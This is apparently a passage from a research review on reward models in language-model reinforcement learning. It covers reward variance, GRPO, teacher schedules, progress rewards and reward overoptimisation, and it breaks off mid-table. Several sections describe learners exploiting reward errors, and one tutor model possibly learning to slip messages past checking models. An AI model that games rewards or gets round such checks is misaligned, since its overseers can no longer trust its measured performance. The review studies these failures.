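Suppose a learner writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. C is the best answer, followed by B and then A. A "flat" teacher ranks all three correctly but gives them nearly the same score. A "sharp" teacher scores C far above the others but wrongly ranks A above B.

If the learner stores a separate number, or logit, for each answer, training changes each logit at a rate of π(y)(r(y) − r̄). This rate is the "push" in the table.

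| Answer | Probability | Flat teacher: score | Flat teacher: push | Sharp teacher: score | Sharp teacher: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.50 | −0.0026 | 0.1 | +0.0152 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | +0.0023 | 0 | −0.0338 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.52 | +0.0003 | 1 | +0.0186 |

The flat teacher's variance is 0.000029 and the sharp teacher's is 0.0201, about 700 times as much. The sharp teacher pushes C's logit up about 63 times as hard, although it ranks only two of the three pairs correctly. By the theorem, the minimum learning time is about nine times as long with the flat teacher. For a learner with one logit per answer, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound that scales with the variance to the power −1/2, which makes the minimum 26 times as long.

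The sharp teacher's mistake does some harm at first, because A gains probability at B's expense. But the average score rises as the learner writes C more often. Once the average passes 0.1, A scores below it and training discourages A too.

Razin and colleagues also proved an extreme version of this result. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate teacher that trains the learner arbitrarily slowly, and a teacher that misranks almost every pair of answers but trains it quickly because it scores one good answer far above the rest. This doesn't mean accuracy is harmful, since at almost any level of accuracy some teachers are fast and others are slow.

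Accuracy is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. There is no training, so only the order of the scores matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. In the example, the flat teacher would pick C whenever it was among the N answers.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences, so its score was the task reward. They trained five other reward models on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had labelled. The five models differed in how many of their training prompts came with the learner's own answers instead of answers from a public dataset.

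They also built an artificial teacher by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This keeps every ranking correct but removes nearly all the signal from those prompts. They then put all the teachers' scores on a common scale.

| Teacher | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% learner's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
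| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial teacher | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Task reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The task reward rose more slowly with the artificial teacher than with teachers that were only about 60% to 66% accurate on-policy. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even raised the task reward faster than training on the task reward itself.

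After one epoch, the improvement in task reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The best predictor, at 0.940, was the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of answers.

These correlations rest on only six teachers, including the artificial one. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy had a correlation of 0.999, so only the artificial teacher makes it possible to tell their effects apart. A reward model trained in the usual way would be unlikely to combine perfect rankings with such flat scores. The experiment confirms that low variance can make an accurate teacher less effective, but not that this often happens in practice.

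Reward variance was a weaker predictor when the researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different model as task reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |

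In the third experiment, the five trained teachers had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so differences in variance could explain little. The combined measure was the best of the three in every experiment.

The results also come from early training, since one epoch covered only about half of the 8,284 prompts and the longest runs lasted six epochs. With longer training on a learned reward model, the task reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accurate teachers also tended to produce the same improvement with less drift from the starting policy.

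The theory is more idealised than the experiments. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small updates, whereas a real learner estimates its gradient from a few answers. The comparisons between fast and slow teachers also assume one logit per answer, although the V^(−1/3) bound covers ordinary language models.

### Different learners need different teachers

Reward variance depends on the learner as well as the teacher. Suppose another learner writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. The sharp teacher's variance falls from 0.0201 to about 0.0025, nearly all of it from mistakenly scoring A above B. The sharp teacher would train this learner to prefer A, the worst answer, while the flat teacher would slowly train it to prefer B. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which each of two teachers is fast for one group of learners and arbitrarily slow for another.

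The experiment tested the idea with four public reward models as teachers. The table shows each teacher's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, and how much the task reward rose for three learners.

| Teacher | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
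| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each of the smaller learners improved most with a different teacher, although the top two results for Pythia-1B are too close to rank. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest benchmark score, and three larger learners also had their highest average results with it, sometimes by a small margin. Benchmark scores can therefore be used to choose a good teacher for some learners, but not for all of them.

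RM-Gemma-2B's rewards had the highest variance for all of these learners and the lowest on-policy accuracy. When it was used to train Pythia-1B, the reward it gave rose by 0.474, the most of any teacher, but the task reward rose by only 0.108, the least. High variance makes the learner increase the teacher's reward faster, even where that reward is inaccurate.

### Does GRPO solve the problem?

Most of these experiments used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt and keeps the size of the differences. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets as an adaptive step size. The learner takes larger steps when the scores are close together.

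In the three-answer example, this removes most of the sharp teacher's advantage. With a large group of answers, the sharp teacher would push C's logit up 2.4 times as hard as the flat teacher, instead of 63 times. Multiplying all the scores for a prompt by 0.001 also divides their standard deviation by 1,000, so the artificial teacher would lose its handicap and, with GRPO, be equivalent to the task reward.

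Razin and colleagues did not run that test. Their GRPO experiments used the four public reward models, apparently with two answers per prompt, and they do not report whether they divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If they did, the two answers would get the same two advantages, equal in size and opposite in sign, whether they scored 0.51 and 0.52 or 0 and 1, so only their ranking would matter. The best teacher for Pythia-1B was GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest variance of the four. For Llama-3.2-1B, the four results were too close to separate. The GRPO runs therefore provide little evidence that low variance slows learning.

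Rescaling enlarges random errors along with real differences. Suppose a judge model's scores for the same answer vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The flat teacher's real differences have a standard deviation of about 0.005, so 22% of the total variance would reflect the quality of the answers, compared with over 99% for the sharp teacher. GRPO would scale both teachers' rewards to the same size, and the flat teacher's updates would be mostly noise.

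*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports this problem in practice. With a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the learner's answers. With sparse, exact rewards, removing it made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) includes a proof that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error in GRPO's gradient estimate is proportional to 1/(K × Var), where K is the number of answers. If the variance falls by a factor of 100, the learner needs 100 times as many answers to keep that minimum the same.

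Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same drawback. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, and it did not change the trends. They suggest sampling more answers per prompt, or training the reward model to leave larger gaps between good and bad answers.

### When a wrong score helps

A year later, some of the same researchers found that high variance at the start is not enough either. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied how a learner can get stuck on a mediocre answer. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a task reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 0.5. Three bad answers, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining probability.

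The average task reward is 0, so training raises the mediocre answer's logit at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the best answer's at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The learner soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. Nearly all its answers then get the same score, so the variance falls close to zero and learning stalls.

Suppose the teacher wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average becomes −0.9, and only the best answer scores above it. Its logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the learner moves straight towards it. The initial variance is 0.19 with this teacher, compared with 0.82 for the task reward, so a teacher with perfect accuracy and more than four times the initial variance can still be slower.

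Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long when the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes that raising one answer's logit has no direct effect on another's. If the mediocre and best answers are similar, learning one can help with the other, and the teacher's mistake may do harm instead of helping.

The same problem can affect rewards written by people. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to write answers that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the answer met both. When one constraint was much easier at first, the learner with partial credit sometimes learned only that one. In this setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Partial credit is therefore safer when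 the learner almost never gets everything right, but riskier when answers often meet only the easy constraint.

### Can a benchmark predict training results?

If some ranking errors are harmless, a better measure of accuracy might exclude them. Shang and colleagues designed one that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when all the worse answers score below the learner's average, because training would discourage those answers anyway.

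They tested this measure with 13 reward models and four learners, again using ArmoRM as the task reward. The measure usually predicted the learners' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They compared only versions of accuracy, so they did not retest reward variance as a predictor.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the learner's gains less well than accuracy on the learner's training prompts did. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward model with the highest published RewardBench 2 score, 84.1, raised the task reward by 0.238, the second-smallest gain of the 13. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest published score, 30.6, and produced the second-largest gain, 0.329. Its high reward variance may have helped, since it also had the highest variance for this learner in the earlier study. But ArmoRM has its own biases,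 and a teacher that shares them would look better in this test than with human raters.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also compared benchmark scores with training results. Eight strong reward models in the on-policy group scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark. Learners trained on their rewards with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the highest-scoring learner. The learners' scores are so close that their order may be due to chance, but a 13-point advantage on the benchmark brought no visible benefit.

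Doing well at best-of-N selection does not guarantee good training results either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model were similarly good at picking the best of several answers, but two of them soon made the learner worse during PPO training. Training can lead the learner to unfamiliar answers that best-of-N selection never tests, because selection chooses only among answers the original model already writes.

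Other researchers have tried to build benchmarks that predict training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) studies judge models that explain their verdicts. Accuracy alone predicted the trained learners' performance poorly, but a score that also checks the judge's reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with that performance on one benchmark. A judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason may be rewarding a trait that merely accompanies quality, such as length, and the learner can then produce more of that trait without improving.

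A developer can also test candidate teachers on the learner's own answers, by sampling several for each training prompt and checking both how each teacher ranks them and how widely its scores vary. This takes little compute compared with training. A short trial training run is a more direct test, but it favours teachers that produce fast early gains, and those teachers do not always work well later in training.

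## Should the teacher change as the learner improves?

A teacher that works well early in training can become useless as the learner improves. For example, a judge model might score a beginner's answers anywhere from 2 to 8 out of 10, but give nearly all of a good learner's answers a 9. The scores are then almost no help in telling which answers are better. A teacher that sets goals has the same problem once the learner can reach all of them in a few steps.

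A teacher can become harmful if the learner overtakes it. Suppose a learner has found that one of two actions is better and takes it 90% of the time, while its teacher still takes each action half the time. Under on-policy distillation, the better action gets a reward of log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 and the worse one gets log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, so training pushes the learner back toward taking each action half the time.

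Huang and colleagues measured this effect with a fixed 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and several increasingly capable versions of a 3-billion-parameter learner. They trained each version for 15 updates on the household tasks in ALFWorld, once with the outcome reward alone and once with distillation added. Distillation helped less as the learner's ability approached the teacher's, and it began to hurt when the two were about equal.

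Changing the teacher also disrupts the learner's updates, which depend on estimates of future reward learned under the old teacher. If the learner estimates a return of 5 from some state and the new teacher's scores add up to about 1, every action looks about 4 worse than expected. Until the estimates adjust, the updates make whatever action the learner tries less likely. Training also becomes harder for people to follow, since a score of 0.6 may no longer mean what it meant earlier.

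### Goals that get harder

Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGo*, trained a teacher to set goals at the edge of the learner's ability. The learner moves around a grid of rooms with keys, doors and other objects. The teacher picks a tile based on the starting layout, and the learner has to change what is on that tile, for example by stepping onto it, picking up a key or opening a door. If this takes t steps out of a maximum of t_max, the learner earns 1 − 0.9t/t_max, so it earns more for finishing sooner. It also receives the task reward.

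The teacher learns by reinforcement too, but its reward depends on a threshold t*:

+0.7 if the learner reaches the goal in t* steps or more

−0.3 if the learner reaches it sooner, or never does

Suppose the threshold t* is 10 steps. The teacher gets a reward of −0.3 if it picks a tile that the learner reaches in 3 steps, or one behind a door that the learner can't open. It gets 0.7 for a slow success, such as a tile across the room that the learner reaches in 14 steps. With practice the learner may reach that tile in 9 steps, and the teacher then has to pick a harder one to get the 0.7. If p is the chance of a slow success, the teacher's expected reward is 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3. The threshold rises by 1 whenever the learner has ten slow successes in a row.

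The teacher also earns the task reward when the learner completes the task, and it gets a bonus for picking tiles whose contents change from one episode to the next, as tiles with keys and doors often do. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) extends the method to goals stated in words.

Campero and colleagues tested AMIGo on three versions of KeyCorridor and three of a maze with obstacles and hidden keys. The table compares AMIGo's average task reward at the end of training with that of the best of five other exploration methods. The maximum reward is just under 1.

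| Task | AMIGo | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridor, medium | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| KeyCorridor, hard | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| KeyCorridor, hardest | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Maze, medium | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Maze, medium-hard | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Maze, hard | 0.17 | 0.00 |

AMIGo outperforms the other methods only on the three hardest tasks, where its results varied greatly between the five runs. On the hard maze, only one run succeeded. The testing procedure otherwise gave the other methods an advantage, since the researchers tried most of them with four combinations of full and partial views of the grid and reported the best.

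The difficulty rule alone did not produce these results. Learners earned nothing on the four harder tasks when the researchers removed the task reward from the teacher's reward, or when they removed the bonus for changing tiles. The threshold measures only how long a goal takes, and an empty corner can take as long to reach as a useful key. Without the task reward, the teacher would also have a reason to steer the learner away from the task once the learner could finish it quickly.

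### A teacher that earns reward for progress

The time a learner takes to reach a goal is an indirect sign of what it is learning. Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, reward the teacher for measured improvement instead. They treat the learner's whole training run as one episode for the teacher. At each step the teacher observes the learner and changes something about its training, and the learner updates its parameters from θ to θ′. The teacher then earns

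r = −1 + m(θ′) − m(θ)

until the learner's performance m reaches a target. The −1 encourages the teacher to get there quickly. The difference, called learning progress, shows straight away whether the last change helped. If performance rises from 0.40 to 0.46, the teacher earns −0.94, and if it falls to 0.37, the teacher earns −1.03.

Without discounting, rewarding the teacher for the learner's progress is a form of potential-based shaping, with the learner's performance as the potential. The teacher therefore gets no extra reward for making the learner forget something and then teaching it again.

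#### How the teacher observes the learner

The learner's parameters in principle contain all the information the teacher needs about the learner, but even a small network has thousands of them, and very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give the teacher a sample of the learner's inputs and the corresponding outputs, such as positions in a maze and the move the learner prefers in each. A network encodes each pair and then combines the codes into one summary that doesn't depend on their order.

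The researchers tested this on two tasks where the teacher chose the learner's practice exercises. In Four Rooms it chose the starting position, and in Fetch Reach it chose the goals for a simulated robot arm. Each score is the area under a new learner's learning curve, which is larger if the learner improves sooner or ends up performing better.

| What the teacher observed | What the teacher earned reward for | Four Rooms | Fetch Reach |
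|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of behaviour | Speed and progress | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| Learner's parameters | Speed and progress | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| Hand-chosen statistics | Speed and progress | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Sample of behaviour | Speed alone | 20.3 | 16.5 |

Progress made a large difference, and so did replacing the parameters with behaviour. Hand-chosen statistics worked nearly as well, and on Fetch Reach the difference was not statistically significant. The teachers in this study controlled the learner's exercises and, in other experiments, step sizes, so the results suggest how to train a teacher that supplies rewards but don't test one. Training also takes a lot of computation, because every episode for the teacher is a complete training run for a learner.

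*RILe* (Albaba, Christen and colleagues, 2024) trains a teacher whose actions are the learner's rewards. The teacher receives the learner's current state and action but not its policy, so it adapts by continuing to train alongside the learner. A network rewards the teacher according to how closely the learner's behaviour resembles an expert's, so the method needs expert examples instead of a measure of progress.

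### Withdrawing the teacher

If a teacher helps mainly at the start, a simpler option is to keep it fixed and reduce its influence. Huang and colleagues do this in GATS (Gap-Adaptive Teacher Scheduling), which adds distillation to the outcome reward with the weight

λ = max(1 − M_S/M_T, 0)

M_S is the learner's average success rate over its last five updates, and M_T is the teacher's average over the last five measurements of its own training. If the teacher's average is 0.74, the weight is 1 for a learner that always fails and 0.5 for one that succeeds 37% of the time. Once the learner's average reaches 0.74, GATS withdraws the teacher permanently.

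The table shows average success rates over five tests in three text environments. Every teacher was smaller than its learner but had already trained on the tasks.

| Teacher and learner size | Teacher itself | Outcome reward alone | Fixed distillation weight | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 7 billion | 40.9% | 53.0% | 39.1% | 64.8% |
| 1.5 and 14 billion | 40.9% | 61.9% | 40.9% | 66.3% |
| 3 and 7 billion | 50.8% | 53.0% | 51.2% | 64.7% |

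With a fixed weight, the learner always ended up within two points of its teacher, even when it could have done much better alone. With GATS, it learned quickly at first and then surpassed the teacher. The advantage remained after counting the computing time used to train and run the teacher. In the third pairing, GATS had a training success rate of 84.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 71.9% for the outcome reward alone at equal computing time.

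It is less clear that the weight has to follow the gap. Huang and colleagues also tried lowering the weight to zero in a straight line. The average score on three tests was 68.3% when the weight reached zero after 20 updates, 59.6% after 40 and 63.3% after 60, compared with 69.7% for GATS. There is no obvious reason why 40 should be the worst, so chance differences between training runs may be several points, and the 1.4-point lead of GATS over the best straight line is weak evidence that following the gap helps. The practical advantage of GATS is that nobody has to search for the right number of updates.

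#### Gradual or abrupt?

In the same experiment, keeping the teacher's weight at 1 for 80 updates and then dropping it to zero gave 57.2%, while lowering it linearly to zero over the same 80 updates gave 63.5%. But the abrupt schedule also gave the teacher twice as much influence in total, and GATS withdrew the teacher after only 29 to 52 updates. The abrupt schedule may therefore have done worse because it kept the teacher too long, rather than because the drop was abrupt.

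Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, compared gradually and abruptly withdrawing a teacher's help from a learner defending a simulated computer network. The teacher was an agent that had trained for 100 episodes. Each version ran ten times, for 500 episodes each time. The effect of withdrawing help depended on how the teacher had been helping.

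In one method, the teacher blocked or discouraged every action except the one it recommended. Learners did well immediately, but their performance dropped when the teacher was removed. Withdrawing the teacher gradually gave the best balance, with a reward of about 50 at the start and a low point of about 40. When the teacher chose only which machine to act on and the learner chose the action, early performance was lower but the drop was smaller. The drop probably happens because the learner has had little practice making its own choices.

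In another method, the learner trained directly to imitate the teacher's recommendations. It matched the teacher by about episode 20, whether the teacher was withdrawn gradually or abruptly. A learner without a teacher matched the teacher by about episode 110 and caught up with the taught learner by about episode 180.

The researchers also gave the learner a bonus reward for following the teacher's advice, which is the closest of their methods to reward shaping. Neither way of withdrawing the bonus made a noticeable difference, because the bonus itself did not help. They tested one set of bonus sizes in one environment, so other bonuses might work better.

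### When to switch between written rewards

A developer with several model-written reward programs could use one while the learner is a beginner and another once it is more skilled. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how to decide when to switch. It pauses training, copies the learner once for each reward, trains the copies briefly and compares them on the same measure of success. Because the copies start from the same policy and value estimates, differences in their results are more likely to come from the rewards.

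The researchers learned little about weak learners from this test. In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, the rewards were nearly indistinguishable at the first checkpoint, and the top-ranked reward often changed when they repeated the test. At a later checkpoint, the same reward ranked first every time. But the result could still depend on the test's length. At checkpoint 1,500, one reward ranked first in every 100-update test and a different one ranked first in every 400-update test.

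Wu and colleagues then compared different times for switching from a dense early reward to one closer to the task. The table shows average success scores over eight runs.

| Schedule | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
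| Switch after twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The short warm-up had the best results, but its lead in best score over using a single reward could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305), and extra training removed most of that lead. The difference in final scores is more encouraging. Learners that trained on the task-like reward throughout lost nearly all of what they had learned, while those that switched kept around 40% of their best score. The best time to switch seems to have been update 50, long before the tests became reliable, so the tests could not have identified it during that run.

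The experiments also showed that changing the reward during training can hurt learning. Three automatic methods that chose a reward repeatedly during training reached best scores of only 0.051 to 0.113, worse than keeping the task-like reward throughout. Resetting the learner's value estimates at the switch raised the paper's measure of instability in those estimates from 0.064 to 3.1 and lowered the final score slightly, to 0.142.

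No single schedule worked in every case. With one set of rewards written by a language model, the short warm-up raised the best score from 0.211 to 0.639. With another set, it raised the score only from 0.145 to 0.207, and separate trial runs led to choosing no warm-up. On a ball-balancing task with a good dense reward, every schedule reached the maximum score, so there was no reason to switch.

### What can go wrong when a teacher earns reward for progress

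A progress reward can favour easy gains. The teacher gets the same reward for raising a learner's accuracy from 50% to 60% as for raising it from 85% to 95%, though the second is usually harder. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest using a logarithm of the error rate as the potential. With −log(1 − m), where m is accuracy, the reward is log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 for the first improvement and log(0.15/0.05) = 1.10 for the second. (The paper omits the minus sign, without which the teacher would lose reward when the learner improved.) Their main experiments use the plain difference.

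They also describe a version for tasks whose scores vary widely in scale, where the teacher gets +1 for any improvement and −1 for any decline. These rewards no longer add up to the learner's net improvement, so the teacher can gain from a decline followed by a recovery. If performance falls by 0.3 in one step and recovers in three steps of 0.1, the teacher receives −1 + 3 = 2 although the learner has gained nothing.

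An old skill can decay without affecting the teacher's reward if the reward doesn't measure that skill. Lewandowski and colleagues measured their reinforcement learners only on the target task, so their results don't show what happened to other abilities. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) adds up progress over several test environments and subtracts a penalty for uneven changes. The penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the changes divided by their average. Gains of 0.1 in each of two environments have no penalty, while a gain of 0.4 in one and a loss of 0.2 in the other have the same total but a ratio of 4.2. However, the formula also penalises improving a weak skill while a strong one stays the same, even though neither has decayed.

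Small amounts of progress are hard to measure. If a learner succeeds about half the time and each test has 100 episodes, the difference between two tests has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A real improvement of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, so a teacher rewarded for the learner's progress would often earn reward for luck.

#### Lessons instead of rewards

A teacher that can talk to its learner can also take the shortcut of giving away the answer. In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to tutor a smaller one in mathematics. The teacher discusses a problem with the student, which then attempts the same problem without further help but can still read the conversation. The teacher's reward is the student's success rate after the lesson minus its success rate without one.

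A checking model prevents the shortcut by blocking any message that reveals the final answer. A second check blocks messages that don't suit the student's assigned way of learning, such as comparing two approaches or seeing one step demonstrated. The teacher has to work out that way of learning from the student's replies.

Students answered 36% of the problems correctly without a lesson, 48.6% after a lesson from the untrained teacher and 69.0% after a lesson from the trained teacher. Part of the gain may come from the teacher learning to get messages past the checks. In a separate comparison of single replies, high school teachers preferred the trained model's reply 79.6% of the time, excluding ties.

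These results show that rewarding improvement can produce better lessons, but they cover only a narrow kind of progress. The student's parameters never change, so it keeps nothing once the conversation is gone. The teacher may also work through everything except the final answer, so a test on a new problem would better show whether the student understood the method. The teacher's accuracy at locating a student's mistake also fell, from 37.1% to 30.3% on a separate tutoring benchmark.

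## How do learners exploit a learned reward, and what prevents it?

Every teacher makes some scoring errors, and training pushes the learner towards the errors that earn it more reward. If the teacher overrates some answers and underrates others, the learner writes more of the overrated ones, so errors that cancelled out on the teacher's test data no longer do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several ways a learner can exploit a learned reward. In the mildest, a score is the answer's real quality plus random noise. Suppose both are normally distributed, with a variance of 3 for quality and 1 for noise. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 4 × 3/(3 + 1) = 3 points above average in quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest.

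The quality of a learner's output can fall once its behaviour moves away from what the reward model was trained on. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learned to favour length. The learner can write answers longer than any in those comparisons, and at some point extra length makes them worse while the score keeps rising. The reward model can remain accurate on its original data throughout.

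### Can a different reward be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising one reward can never lower another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a learner that improves on one reward cannot get worse on the other.

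Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom leaves out the kitchen but is still unhackable if the robot always makes the same choice of rooms, because no choice that earns more reward is worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less to the owner.

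Even the two-room reward can be hacked if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns an average reward of 0.5 and is worth an average of 0.5 to the owner. It scores higher than a robot that always cleans only the kitchen, which earns no reward but is worth 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also assumes that the set of possible policies contains an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities can vary slightly in every direction. Under these conditions, two reward functions that form an unhackable pair must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of them gives every policy the same return.

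The reason is that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a)

where F(s,a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in these visit counts raises one sum and lowers the other. An open set of policies always includes such a change.

Policy-gradient learners choose actions with adjustable probabilities, so the theorem applies to them. It still applies if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because these sets also contain open sets. Potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change how policies rank. For a finite set of policies, there are always unhackable rewards that rank them differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set of two policies, the best one under the repaired reward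 and a reference policy.

The theorem applies equally to learned and hand-written rewards, and it doesn't predict how often learners will exploit them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts cases that hardly matter, such as a policy that behaves very well but earns little reward, which training would be unlikely to find. In practice, a developer needs to know how far a learner can optimise a particular reward before it starts to exploit it.

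### The overoptimisation curve

To measure this, Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of far more answers than people could judge, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against them, and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed these formulas:

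Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the benefit of following the reward model, and β describes how quickly the model's errors reduce that benefit. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning peaks at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4, where the gold score has risen by 1.36. At a divergence of about 55 the gain is gone, and further training leaves the learner worse than when it started. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak comes at a divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before the gold score peaks.

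Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A learner with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, but these were the only two sizes tested.

The curves are averages over many questions. One was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers a small reward model picked from increasingly large samples.

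| Number of answers | Answer picked | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer ranked first among 10 candidates but not among 100. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far a small model's judgements differ from a large model's. In real training, the labels may also not match what people want.

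*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula for the overoptimization curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

#### How much does more data help?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

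σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift cannot raise this limit, but it can still lead the learner to exploit the reward model's errors.

With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore supports less than twice as much drift, and the maximum gain rises by 38%. The theory assumes for simplicity that each answer's reward is independent of the others. When the researchers tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

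### How do learners exploit judges and rubrics?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions. A judge model graded each answer against a rubric. The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured how many of those judgments a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

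| Judge during training | Medical: rejected by the panel | Science: rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
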